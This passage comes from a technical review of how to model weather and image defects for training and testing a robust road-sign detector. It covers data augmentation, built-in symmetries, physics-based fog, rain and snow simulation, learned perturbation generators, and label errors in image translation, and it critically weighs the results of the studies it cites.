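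The remedy is to crop the cars less, not the wheels. Kirichenko and colleagues reduced cropping for the 50 classes with the largest increase in false positives. Accuracy on the worst-hit classes rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, while the overall average fell by only 0.1 points. Balestriero and colleagues had tried not augmenting the classes that suffered, but in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison this lowered accuracy on the worst-hit classes to 43.0%. A project should therefore check accuracy for every kind of sign and record which wrong answers become more common, since an average over 43 kinds can hide a dangerous loss on one.

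### Mixing operations and choosing among them

So far each formula has stood for a particular condition. Engineers can also combine simple operations to prepare a network for defects that they have not listed. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) designed *AugMix* for this purpose. For each training image x it works as follows:

1. Build three chains, each of one to three random operations, such as a rotation, a shift or a reduction in the number of brightness levels. Apply each chain to the original image.
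2. Draw three random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, and average the three results using these weights.
3. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1 and blend the average with the original: x_mix = m x + (1 − m) Σ wᵢ chainᵢ(x).
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second mixed image.
5. Run the network on the original and both mixed images. Add to the usual training loss on the original a penalty that grows as the three outputs disagree.

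A long chain of operations adds variety, but it can also distort an image until its label is wrong. Blending limits the effect of a bad chain on the final image. With m = 0.4 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original makes up 40% of the final image and the three altered copies make up 30%, 18% and 12%.

To compute the penalty in the last step, AugMix averages the network's three sets of class probabilities and measures how far each set is from that average (the Jensen–Shannon divergence). The penalty is zero only if all three sets are identical.

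AugMix images look like several overlaid exposures, which no camera on a car would record, so they are useful for training a sign detector but not for testing it. Researchers often compare learned nuisance models with AugMix.

Someone still has to choose the operations and their strengths. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) automated this choice. One network generates a set of rules, such as "rotate with probability 0.7 at strength 2, then shift the colours". A second network trains with those rules, and its accuracy on held-out images serves as feedback for the first. With 16 operations, 10 strengths and 11 probabilities, there are about 10³² possible sets of five two-step rules. The search took thousands of GPU hours.

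Müller and Hutter (2021) then showed in *TrivialAugment* that almost none of that effort was necessary. Their method applies one randomly chosen operation to each image, at a random strength. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, it reached 78.1% accuracy, against 77.6% for AutoAugment. The comparison used ordinary photographs, so it doesn't show which method is better in bad weather.

AutoAugment's nuisance model is still hand-specified, because people wrote the operations and the search only chooses how often and how strongly to apply them. The search cannot add an effect such as snow if nobody included it in the list of operations.

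### Building a symmetry into the network

Engineers can design a network so that rotating the image has a known effect on its output, instead of training it on many rotated images. A function f is invariant to a change T if f(Tx) = f(x), meaning the output stays the same, and equivariant if f(Tx) = Tf(x), meaning the output changes in the same way as the image. A classifier should be invariant to a small tilt, while a detector should be equivariant because its boxes have to turn with the objects.

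Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025), in *Flopping for FLOPs*, explain the method with mirror images. They divide the numbers inside the network into a symmetric half and an antisymmetric half. Mirroring the image leaves the symmetric numbers unchanged and reverses the sign of the antisymmetric ones. They set every weight connecting the halves to zero, because a layer that added antisymmetric numbers to symmetric ones would break this pattern. If the last layer uses only the symmetric half, the network gives the same answer for an image and its mirror image. Leaving out the connecting weights also halves the arithmetic in these layers.

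Whether building a symmetry into a network beats learning it from data seems to depend mostly on the amount of data. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, built symmetry under quarter-turns into ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier, and compared it with the ordinary version on nine datasets of 3,300 to 262,000 images. Trained from scratch, the modified network was 10.26 points more accurate on average. This advantage shrank by 9.72 points for each tenfold increase in data and would vanish at about 267,000 images. When both networks were first trained on ImageNet, the modified one was 2.84 points less accurate.

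Rotating the training images by random quarter-turns lowered the ordinary network's score by 7.71 points. Most of the nine datasets consist of photographs in their normal orientation, so the network had to learn orientations that the tests never included. On microscope images of tissue, which have no natural orientation, the score fell by 0.7 points. Random rotations of up to 30 degrees lowered the score by only about 2 points on average.

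The network that gained 10.26 points wasn't invariant, because its internal layers preserved information about orientation that its final layer could use. A version with invariant output gained only about 5.3 points. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) gives a mathematical reason for such a gap. If a network is fully equivariant and its training loss ignores orientation, it learns exactly the same thing from upright photographs as from photographs turned every possible way, so it can't use the fact that most things in photographs are the right way up.

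With enough data the penalty can disappear. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) built invariance to quarter-turns and mirroring into a large vision transformer and trained it on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. It scored 84.7%, compared with 84.6% for the standard network, and used 38% less arithmetic. Randomly rotating the photographs lowered the standard network's score by 12.6 points but didn't affect the invariant network's. This casts some doubt on 267,000 images as a general break-even point, though the two studies used different networks and training methods.

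Augmentation does not fully close the gap in robustness. In *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026), an ordinary network trained on images at all angles still had scores ranging from 85.0% to 86.5% across the four quarter-turns, while the equivariant network's scores stayed between 88.4% and 88.6%. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports a case in which augmentation never matched the equivariant network's accuracy. However, that equivariant network in effect averaged over all rotated versions of each test image, while the augmented network processed each image only once, so a fairer comparison would let both average. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that learned equivariance weakens on images unlike the training data, which is where safety engineers need it most.

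Outside photography, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained networks to predict how solid objects collide. With augmentation and enough passes through the training set, the non-equivariant network no longer needed more data than the equivariant one. With unlimited data, the equivariant network was still better at every computing budget they tried. The symmetry is exact here, since the laws of motion are the same in every direction.

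Road signs can change meaning when mirrored or rotated. Mirroring turns a "keep left" arrow into "keep right", and a quarter-turn changes "straight ahead" into an order to turn. An engineer can't solve this by building in a symmetry that covers only 10 degrees. If a network gives the same answer for any image and its copy turned by 10 degrees, it must also give that answer when the copy is turned again, because the copy is itself an image. After nine turns, the network has to treat "straight ahead" and "turn right" as the same sign.

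A compromise is to build the symmetry into the early layers, which respond to edges and corners at every angle, and leave the later layers unconstrained. Nordström and colleagues' network of this kind scored 85.0% with 39% less arithmetic than the standard one, but it lost 13.4 points on rotated photographs. This design would reduce the computation a sign detector needs without making it robust to tilt, so the engineer would still have to train it on images tilted within the range the camera mount allows.

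## Simulating fog, rain and snow from physics

For the sign detector, fog is the next easiest factor after camera tilt, provided that someone can supply the distance to everything in view.

### The fog formula

Light from a parked car has to cross the fog to reach the camera. Over each short stretch ds of the path, droplets scatter a fraction β ds of the light out of the way, where β is a number per metre that grows with the thickness of the fog. After a distance d, the fraction left is

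t = exp(−βd).

The droplets also scatter daylight towards the camera, which is why fog looks bright. Let A, the airlight, be the colour of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. A stretch of fog at distance s from the camera contributes Aβ ds, and a fraction exp(−βs) of that arrives. Adding up all the stretches between the camera and the car gives

∫₀ᵈ A β exp(−βs) ds = A(1 − exp(−βd)) = A(1 − t).

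If a pixel has brightness J in clear air, its brightness in fog is therefore

I = J t + A(1 − t).

This is Koschmieder's law, from 1924. In the nuisance model, x is the clear photograph and δ is the pair (β, A). *DehazeNeRF* (2023) gives a similar derivation and its assumptions: the droplets neither emit nor absorb light, each ray scatters only once, and the fog and daylight are the same everywhere. Because I and J are amounts of light, software should, strictly speaking, undo the camera's compression first, as with exposure.

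At the visibility distance V, 5% of the contrast is left, so exp(−βV) = 0.05 and V = 2.996/β, or about 3/β. At 150 metres of visibility, β is 0.02 per metre. For a car 50 metres away, t = exp(−1) = 0.37. Suppose the car has a brightness of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, the road beside it 0.50 and the airlight 0.80. Fog raises the car's brightness to 0.62 and the road's to 0.69. The airlight adds the same amount to both, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.20 × 0.37, or about 0.07.

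An error in the distance changes t. If an engineer's estimate is 15% too long, the car seems to be at 57.5 metres and t falls to 0.32. If it is 15% too short, t rises to 0.43. When the whole scene is off by the same percentage, the foggy image is still plausible but its label is wrong, since an image labelled 150 metres shows a visibility of 130 or 176 metres. Errors at the edges of objects are worse. If the software gives the rim of a sign 20 metres away the distance of a building at 100 metres, t on the rim drops from 0.67 to 0.14. This gives the sign a thick grey outline that real fog would never produce, and a network could learn to use it as a cue.

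### Foggy Cityscapes and the problem of distance

In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) applied the formula to Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken with two cameras side by side. Comparing the two views gives distances, but with many holes and errors. To repair these, they divided each photograph into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fitted a flat surface to the distances in each reliable patch. For patches without enough good measurements, they used the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour. A final filter aligned the fog with the edges in the photograph. The resulting dataset, Foggy Cityscapes, has five fog densities, with visibility from 600 down to 50 metres.

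Most of the photographs were unsuitable. Sunny scenes have sharp shadows and strong contrast, which the formula fades but does not remove, while real foggy scenes have neither. Only 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled images had both an overcast sky and an airlight colour that came from the sky.

The researchers then took a network trained to label every pixel of clear Cityscapes images and trained it further on 498 of the foggy ones. On 101 real foggy photographs, its overlap score rose from 34.9% to 37.8%. The score was only 36.2% when they filled in missing distances more crudely, by copying the nearest known value. When they kept the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) constant instead of shrinking it, the score was 34.4%, slightly worse than with no fog training.

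Later versions improved the distances. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) used the outlines of labelled objects to keep the fog from bleeding across edges. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) used computer-generated streets, where every distance is known, and its fog looked much more realistic. It also pointed out the common mistake of treating the depth that datasets usually record, which is how far ahead of the camera a point lies, as the length of the path its light takes. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the path to a point 500 pixels from the image centre is 12% longer than the depth, an error almost as large as the one in the example above.

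Some networks that estimate distance from a single photograph give only relative distance, without a unit, so a β applied to those distances has no physical unit either. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) varied β from 0.4 to 3.6 on such distances, and those settings cannot be converted into metres of visibility. Verbal labels are also inconsistent. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) uses "heavy" for fog with 300 to 500 metres of visibility, while other researchers call 150 metres "moderate". A team whose operating domain ends at 100 metres of visibility therefore needs distances in metres and a β calculated from that visibility.

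### Clear2Fog

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, May 2026) describes Clear2Fog, which needs only a single clear photograph and a chosen visibility to simulate fog. The method can also add matching fog to lidar data.

A network called Depth Pro first estimates the distance in metres to every pixel. Its average error was about 15% on KITTI, a German driving dataset. Mohamed and Huang also tried a network that fills in the gaps between lidar measurements, and its error was 5%. But lidar gets no return from the sky, and this network placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away. In simulated fog with 150 metres of visibility, about 40% of the sky's blue would have shown through. Depth Pro placed the sky more than two kilometres away, where the fog formula hides it completely, and ran 23 times faster.

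The program next chooses the airlight. It takes a candidate colour from pixels more than 1,000 metres away, to avoid sampling a nearby white wall. It then keeps only that colour's brightness, limits it to between 0.637 and 0.856, and uses the resulting grey for the whole image. Fog droplets scatter all colours about equally, so a blue tint copied from a clear sky would be wrong. The two limits are the average brightnesses of two driving datasets, Seeing Through Fog and ACDC, based on over 2,000 real daytime fog photographs in total. Much of the real fog in the darker dataset must therefore be darker than any fog Clear2Fog can produce.

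The program then applies the formula, which comes from physics, while d comes from a trained network and the range of A comes from real photographs. Clear2Fog still counts as hand-specified despite these learned parts, but an engineer who uses it has to check the network as well as the formula. Depth Pro sometimes misjudges transparent surfaces and fine detail, which makes the fog wrong in those places.

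For lidar, Clear2Fog uses the method from *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021). A laser pulse crosses the fog twice, so the return from an object at distance R weakens by a factor of exp(−2βR). In the example fog, 14% of the return from an object at 50 metres is left. The droplets also reflect some of the pulse. For each measured point, the program calculates the returns from the object and the fog. If the fog's return is stronger, the program moves the point closer to the car, creating a false "ghost" point. This explains why ghost points in real data crowd the open side of a road and are rare on the side with a hill, since a nearby hill returns a stronger signal than the fog does. The constant for how well objects reflect the laser is not derived from physics, and Hahner and colleagues adjusted it until the intensities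 resembled those in real fog.

Five lidar detectors trained with this simulated fog were tested on 786 real scenes in dense fog. Their scores for cars rose by 1.0 to 4.6 points out of 100, and their clear-weather scores hardly changed. The gap between clear weather and dense fog had been 31 to 39 points, so most of it remained.

A system that combines camera and lidar needs the same simulated fog in both, or it will learn to rely on whichever sensor the simulation left clear. Simulating the two together also gives every image a known visibility, which real fog datasets usually lack. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) used camera and lidar fog with visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 metres to find where detection begins to fail.

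### How much Clear2Fog helps a detector

Mohamed and Huang showed 22 non-experts 20 street scenes, each with fog from Clear2Fog and from Multifog KITTI, an older simulated dataset, at the same visibility. The participants chose Clear2Fog as more realistic in 409 of 440 judgements (93%). They did not compare the images with real fog, so the result doesn't show how close either simulation is to a photograph.

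The main experiment used 270,000 clear daytime images from the self-driving company Waymo. One foggy copy of these images had a fixed visibility of 150 metres, while in a mixed copy each scene had a visibility of 50, 100, 150, 200 or 300 metres. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors to find vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and measured their mean average precision (mAP), a standard score that rewards finding objects and penalizes false alarms. The table gives mAP from 0 to 100 for one detector, Faster R-CNN, trained on all the images.

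| Training images | Clear test | Simulated fog, 150 m | Simulated fog, mixed | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 33.5 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Fixed fog | 29.3 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 6.3 |
| Mixed fog | 30.8 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 5.9 |

In simulated fog, training on a mix of densities worked as well as training only at 150 metres visibility when tested at 150 metres, and better at every other visibility.

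Mohamed and Huang also concluded that mixed fog reduces the data needed by a quarter. They compared detectors trained on 75% of the mixed images with detectors trained on all the fixed ones, using two types of detector and two foggy test sets. They found no statistically significant difference in three of the four comparisons, and in the fourth the detector with less data scored 0.85 points lower. With only three training runs per setting, a real difference could easily go unnoticed. The last quarter of the images also added little. In the fourth comparison, the detector trained on 75% of the fixed images scored 31.3, slightly more than the 31.1 from 75% of the mixed ones, so mixing did not reduce the data needed there.

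Mohamed and Huang also tested the detectors on 1,140 real fog images from Seeing Through Fog, and the one trained without any fog did best. All the scores were very low, partly because the real images come from a different region and camera. Still, training on simulated fog had added more than five points in simulated fog, so a team that tested its detector only on Clear2Fog images would have badly overestimated the benefit.

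The next experiment used simulated fog to prepare detectors for real fog. The detectors were trained first on simulated fog, then on about 70% of the real images, and were tested on about 170 others. A detector that skipped the simulated fog scored 25.5.

| Simulated fog used first | Ordinary learning rate | Ten times the ordinary rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear2Fog, fixed | 24.5 | 25.7 |
| Clear2Fog, mixed | 24.9 | 26.1 |
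| Multifog KITTI | 23.6 | 26.7 |

At the ordinary learning rate, the simulated fog made the detectors worse. At ten times that rate, the detectors gained up to 1.17 points over real data alone (0.0117 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1). The largest gain came from the older dataset, while Clear2Fog's best was 0.57 points. At even higher rates, the scores fell again and training eventually broke down.

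Even these small gains are doubtful. The methods section lists one random seed for the fine-tuning runs, although the results appear as averages over three. Mohamed and Huang compared learning rates on the test images, which favours whichever rate suited those 170 pictures. They gave no score for real data alone at the higher rate. They also did not test a detector trained first on the same street scenes without fog, so any benefit could come from the extra scenes rather than the fog.

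In a separate comparison, both simulations used the same KITTI photographs and the same distances from Depth Pro, so they differed mainly in the airlight. After further training on real fog, the detectors scored 27.2 with mixed Clear2Fog images and 27.9 with the Multifog method, a difference well within the variation between runs. The fog that people overwhelmingly preferred was therefore no better for training. This is a reason to judge the sign detector's training images by its accuracy on real fog rather than by how the images look.

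### What the fog formula leaves out

Real fog is often patchy. The fraction of light that gets through then depends on the density along the whole path,

t = exp(−∫ β(s) ds),

and a single visibility no longer describes the scene. Beregi-Kovacs, Harangi and colleagues (2025), in *Generation of Synthetic Non-Homogeneous Fog by Discretized Radiative Transfer Equation*, divided the space in front of the camera into steps and calculated at each step how much light the fog removed and how much it scattered in from other directions. Their images were closer to real fog than the simple formula's, with a 10% lower Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares how a neural network responds to two sets of images. The price is a large amount of memory. They also fitted the fog's density and scattering to matching cloudy and foggy photographs, so this more thorough physics model is partly learned as well.

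At night the airlight varies across the scene. A street lamp makes a bright halo, and headlights light up the fog just in front of the car. The formula assumes one uniform colour instead. To simulate these effects properly, a program has to trace many rays of light as they bounce between lamps, droplets and surfaces. It needs a 3D model of the scene to do this, because a photograph doesn't record where the light came from.

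Ben-Daoued, Duthon and Bernardin (2023), in *SWEET*, compared such ray tracing with the formula in a virtual street. In daylight, the formula's image was too bright and lacked the blur that repeated scattering causes. Two pedestrians who were invisible in the ray-traced fog were still partly visible in the formula's image. There was no real photograph of the scene to check either image against, but if the ray tracing is right, a test with the formula is too easy in the conditions where a mistake is most dangerous.

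The formula also gets camera noise wrong. A real sensor adds noise after the light has crossed the fog, whereas the formula fades the noise in the clear photograph along with everything else. In real fog, a weak contrast of 0.07 is therefore obscured by more noise than in a simulated image. *SynFog* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2024) combines ray tracing with a detailed camera model. The simulation was checked against a small glass chamber filled with measured fog. The colours of a test card in the chamber changed with fog density as the simulation predicted, not as the formula predicted.

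They then trained a network to remove fog from images, used it on real foggy photographs, and ran a standard detector on the results. On photographs from Zurich, training with their ray-traced fog gave an mAP of 69.7, while the same virtual scenes with formula fog gave 59.7. On Seeing Through Fog, both gave 55.3. The formula can't account for the whole ten-point gap in Zurich, because the same network scored 67.9 when trained on Foggy Cityscapes, which also uses the formula but has real streets and more images. In a separate test with another fog-removal network, simulating the sensor noise raised mAP by 2.0 points in Zurich and 0.8 on Seeing Through Fog.

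The formula is probably good enough for training a sign detector for moderate fog in daylight. It takes little compute, its parameter has a physical unit, and it does far better than the fog filters in image libraries, which ignore distance. It is not reliable enough for testing on dense fog or night driving.

### Rain

Most raindrops are too small or too far away to show up individually, and together they act like thin fog. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, modelled this part with

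t = exp(−0.312 R^0.67 d),

where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and d must be in kilometres for the numbers to make sense. In a downpour of 50 mm per hour, an object 50 metres away keeps 81% of its contrast. By their calculation, only about 1% of the drops cover more than a pixel, but those are the ones that appear as streaks, and no formula for single pixels can produce them.

A particle simulator calculates where each visible drop is when the shutter opens and closes, taking the car's speed into account. The program then picks a matching streak from a library of 20 streak images and stretches it between the two positions. Each streak comes in ten versions because drops wobble as they fall. A drop acts as a tiny wide-angle lens and gathers light from a field of 165 degrees, so the program estimates the light from the surroundings to set the streak's brightness. It then blurs streaks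 that are out of focus and blends them into the picture. At a rainfall rate of 100 mm per hour, this took about two minutes per image.

The simulated images show falling rain but no wet road, reflections or rain clouds. When 67 people rated how realistic the rain looked on a scale from 0 to 1, real photographs averaged 0.77 and the simulated images 0.44. An image generator trained on rainy photographs scored 0.68. However, it could not control the amount of rain, and it once drew the reflection of a pole that didn't exist.

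Tremblay and colleagues also trained a detector on the simulated rain and tested it on 609 real rainy images. Its mAP rose from 16.3 to 19.7, an improvement they called "quite modest", compared with about 33 in clear weather. The test images showed dark skies and blurred drops on the lens but no visible falling rain, so the gain, though real, is not evidence that the simulated streaks were accurate. The sign detector needs separate models for drops on the lens and streaks in the air.

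### Snow and wet surfaces

Falling snow also needs to be simulated as particles, and their appearance depends heavily on the car's speed. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure of 5 milliseconds, and a flake two metres ahead and half a metre to the right is falling at 2 metres per second. If the car is parked, the flake leaves a downward streak 5 pixels long. At 72 km/h, the car moves 10 centimetres closer during the exposure, so the flake also moves 13 pixels outwards in the image. Snow simulated for a parked car would therefore have streaks of the wrong length and direction for a moving one.

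Recent simulators build a 3D model of a street from driving video and let the particles fall through it. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) moves 6,000 flakes with gravity and a light wind. *WeatherCity* (2026) adds random turbulence to make the flakes flutter. In its lidar simulation, *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) sets flake width by multiplying the diameter of the melted drop by up to five, with low values for wet, compact snow and high values for dry, loose flakes. An engineer who sets a range for snowfall also has to set one for flake size, because a flake five times as wide blocks 25 times the area.

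Water and snow on the ground also change the image, and they depend on earlier weather. A road stays wet after the rain stops, and snow can cover it under a clear sky, so *muSync-GS* (2026) ties the number of falling particles to the precipitation rate but controls build-up on the road separately. For wet roads, it needs the orientation of each surface to calculate reflections, which grow stronger at shallow viewing angles. Even a good 3D model lacks some of the necessary detail, such as the dips that hold puddles. These may be only millimetres deep and do not show in ordinary driving video, so *AutoWeather4D* places puddles with a random pattern.

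*Weather-Magician* (2025) lays snow on surfaces by scattering snow particles over the reconstructed scene, fitting small flat patches to them and filling the patches in. Sometimes snow that should be hidden behind an object shows through it. *muSync-GS* adapted the method, using the direction each surface faces to decide where snow collects. That works for roads and roofs, but none of these simulators models wet snow sticking to the vertical face of a road sign.

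## Learning a nuisance model from example images

An engineer can fit a nuisance model for snow on signs without a formula for where snow sticks, using pairs of photographs taken before and after a crew brushes each sign clean. For most other weather, unpaired photographs are much easier to collect. A generator can learn from either kind of data, but only paired data includes the correct output for a given photograph.

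### Fitting a generator to paired images

Wong and Kolter used a conditional variational autoencoder, which combines three networks. Let x be the clean image, x̃ the altered image of the same scene, and z the code, a short list of numbers that serves as the nuisance parameter δ.

1. The encoder takes both images and outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code. Since it receives the altered image, the code can record how much snow there is and where.
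2. The prior network takes only the clean image and outputs its own mean μ(x) and spread σ(x) for each number. These describe which codes are plausible before anyone knows how the scene will change.
3. The decoder takes the clean image and a code drawn at random from the encoder's range, and outputs an image g(z, x).

Training adjusts all three networks to reduce

½‖g(z, x) − x̃‖² + KL(encoder's range ‖ prior's range).

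The squared difference trains the decoder to reproduce the altered image. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. The KL term keeps the encoder's codes in a range that the prior network can predict from the clean image alone. Without it, the encoder could produce arbitrary codes, and an engineer wouldn't know which to choose for a new photograph that has no altered version.

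To alter a new photograph x, the engineer picks a vector u with ‖u‖ ≤ ε, computes z = μ(x) + σ(x)u, and runs the decoder g on z and x. The possible outputs form the learned set {g(z, x) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε}.

Wong and Kolter set ε to the largest distance between the encoder's mean and the prior network's mean for any pair held out from training. A single unusual pair can therefore determine the size of the whole set. For CIFAR-10, ε was 28, although three quarters of the pairs lay within 10.2. They argued that when defending against attacks, a set that is too large is usually better than one that is too small. But when they searched the full set for lighting that would fool a network, the generator began to produce dark shadows that obscured the objects, so a set that large no longer preserves labels.

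ε is also hard to relate to an operating domain. On CIFAR-10, each type of image defect occupied its own range of distances. Cutting the radius to 5 removed snow, fog and frost but kept all the motion blur and JPEG compression. Reducing ε would therefore remove snow instead of making it lighter, because the training images showed every defect at its highest severity and the generator had no examples of light snow.

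### Two tests of a learned set

Wong and Kolter defined two properties that a learned set should have. The necessary subset property formalizes their test of coverage. It requires a small approximation error, the smallest difference between the real altered image and any image in the set:

min over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of d(g(z, x), x̃),

where d is the average squared difference per pixel. The sufficient likelihood property requires the real altered image to be reasonably probable when codes are random. They measure it by the average error over random codes. A set could contain a perfect match for a snowy photograph at only one setting in a million. It would have the necessary subset property, but a network trained on random settings would almost never encounter that image.

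They also proved a theorem about each property. Let D be the average squared error of the decoder on codes from the encoder's range for one pair, this time summed over the pixels. Let Kᵢ limit the mismatch between the encoder and the prior network in the i-th number of the code. Choose a fraction 1 − α, such as one half, and let r be the radius that contains that fraction of a standard normal distribution. Then some code within

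ε = B r + √(Σ Kᵢ)

produces an image with a squared error of at most D/(1 − α). The number B depends on the Kᵢ and approaches 1 as they approach zero.

The proof has two steps. First, at least one code in the central half of the encoder's range must have an error of 2D or less, because otherwise the average error would exceed D. Second, the encoder's range lies close to the prior network's range, so this code can't be far from the prior's mean and is therefore inside the learned set.

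The theorem on sufficient likelihood bounds the average squared error of random codes within radius r by D·H/(1 − α), where H grows exponentially with the mismatch. On CIFAR-10 the total mismatch was 69, which makes H so large that the measured average error is much better evidence than this bound.

Both theorems assume that training has made D and the Kᵢ small, but autoencoders of this type often don't reach the ideal values. Neither theorem limits how bad the other images in the set can be. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error that is zero everywhere except for a triangular spike of height a and width 2/a². If a is 100, the error reaches 100 at the spike but averages less than 0.01. Random checks would almost certainly miss the spike, but a search for the worst setting might find it.

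They applied both tests to three datasets. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they rotated each digit by up to 45 degrees, rescaled it and moved it. For CIFAR-10, they used 12 of the synthetic defects, including snow and fog. The third dataset contains photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each under 25 different lightings.

| Dataset | Closest image in the set | Average random image | Worst image found in the set |
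|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, moved and rotated | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic defects | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Real scenes, changed lighting | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.07 per pixel, or 18 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The MNIST row is not comparable with the other rows. Two images with values between 0 and 1 cannot have an error of 1.03, so that row must use a different scale or include outputs outside the normal range. A random image should have a larger error than the closest one, since it usually shows a different defect from the one in the photograph.

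An average over pixels can hide the errors that matter most for road signs. Suppose a sign fills 1% of a street scene and the generator is off by 0.5 on every pixel of the sign. That adds only 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 to the mean squared error, half the average for CIFAR-10. Measuring the error on the sign separately would reveal the problem.

The rotation result also depended on geometry that people had supplied, because the MNIST decoder contained five spatial transformers, modules designed to rotate, scale and shift an image. Wong and Kolter included MNIST only as a check, and they point out that an exact formula will always beat a learned approximation. Camera tilt has an exact formula, the homography, so engineers should use that instead of a learned model.

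### Conditions missing from the pairs

Wong and Kolter held back 30 scenes for the lighting test. The low error of 0.006 on these scenes shows that the generator can relight rooms and objects it was not trained on. But the test scenes had the same 25 lightings as the training scenes, so the test did not measure whether the generator can reproduce any other lighting, such as low sun shining straight into the lens.

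The same limit applies to any test on held-out pairs. The test error is an average over the conditions in those pairs, so if none of them shows wet snow, two generators can have the same test error even if one renders wet snow well and the other cannot produce it at all. The theorems don't help either, because they apply to one pair at a time, and only if D and the Kᵢ are small for that pair, which nobody can check without a photograph of the missing condition.

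A more informative test is to hold back an entire condition. A team with image pairs for dry snow, wet snow and ice on signs could train on two conditions and measure the approximation error on the third. Wong and Kolter had three extra effects for CIFAR-10 (Gaussian blur, spatter and oversaturated colour), but used them to test classifiers, not the generator. Holding back a condition would still only cover conditions that the team had photographed.

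The crew with the brush may also collect too few pairs, perhaps a few hundred in a winter. On MNIST, one altered copy of each digit gave an approximation error of 0.10, as good as an unlimited supply of copies. But that still required 59,000 digits, each altered differently, and CIFAR-10 provided about 600,000 pairs.

### Translating between unpaired collections

Robey and colleagues fitted G to two unpaired collections, A of clear images and B of snowy ones. They aimed for G(x, δ) to have the same probability distribution as the images in B when x comes from A and δ is random.

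They used MUNIT, a translation network from 2018. It represents every image by a content code, meant to hold the layout and the identity of the sign, and a nuisance code, meant to hold the weather. To add snow, it works as follows:

1. The encoder for clear images splits x into its content code and its nuisance code.
2. The program discards the nuisance code and draws a new one at random. This is δ.
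3. The decoder for snowy images combines the old content code with δ and outputs G(x, δ).

A matching encoder and decoder translate snowy images into clear ones. Training uses four losses. The first penalizes differences between an image and its reconstruction from its own two codes. The second and third penalize differences between the content and nuisance codes used to generate a translated image and those recovered by encoding it again. The fourth comes from a discriminator, a network trained at the same time to distinguish real snowy images from generated ones. The generator's loss falls as the discriminator makes more mistakes.

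None of the four losses uses the label. Suppose that half the signs in each collection are 60s and half are 80s, and that G turns every clear 60 into a snowy 80 and every clear 80 into a snowy 60. Half the outputs are still snowy 60s and half snowy 80s, so their distribution matches that of the real snowy images perfectly, and the discriminator can't distinguish the two. The snowy encoder can give a snowy 80 the content code that the clear encoder gives a 60, and vice versa, so all the codes and images are still reconstructed correctly. Every loss is then as low as it would be for a correct translation, even though every translated image has the wrong label.

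A complete swap is unlikely in practice because these networks change colours and textures more easily than they redraw digits, but the losses do not enforce this tendency. Robey and colleagues limit the method to generators that preserve the label, so label preservation is an assumption that an engineer has to check. They also acknowledge that nothing guarantees that a learned model reflects natural conditions.

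### Content that appears or disappears

The danger is greater when the proportions of each sign differ between the two collections. Suppose signs showing 60 make up half of the clear images but only a fifth of the snowy ones, perhaps because the snowy photographs come from faster roads. A generator that preserves every label will produce too many snowy 60s, which the discriminator can detect. To match the snowy collection exactly, the generator has to turn three-fifths of the 60s into 80s.

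Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed this effect in brain scans. They trained networks to translate one type of MRI scan into another, using synthetic scans, half of which showed tumours. They varied the share of scans with tumours in the target collection from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, and trained three kinds of network on each mixture. A separate classifier judged whether the translated scans showed tumours.

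The results for CycleGAN, which learns from unpaired images, changed most. The classifier detected tumours in more of the translated scans as the share of target images with tumours rose. The network removed tumours from the scans of sick patients when no target images had them, and added tumours to healthy brains when all target images did. CycleGAN penalizes differences between an image and the result of translating it there and back, but this did not prevent the errors. A network can encode the information needed for the reverse translation in faint patterns in the translated image.

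The classifier was only 80% accurate, so its label for any one scan is doubtful. But the same classifier labeled all the mixtures, and random mistakes would not produce a steady trend across them. The mixtures at the extremes are deliberately unrealistic, so the trend is good evidence that the failure can happen, but not of how often it happens in ordinary data.

Training on paired scans reduced the problem. A network with paired scans and a discriminator gave more stable diagnoses, although its pixel errors still varied with the mixture. The least biased network used paired scans without a discriminator and minimized the difference at each pixel. It failed clearly only when it had to translate a tumour after training on scans without any. Wong and Kolter's autoencoder also compares paired images pixel by pixel without a discriminator, so it should have the same strength and weakness.

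Cohen and colleagues warned against using translated scans for diagnosis, but did not want to discourage their use as extra training data. That exception is too generous for road signs, because the training label becomes wrong if translation loses a digit.

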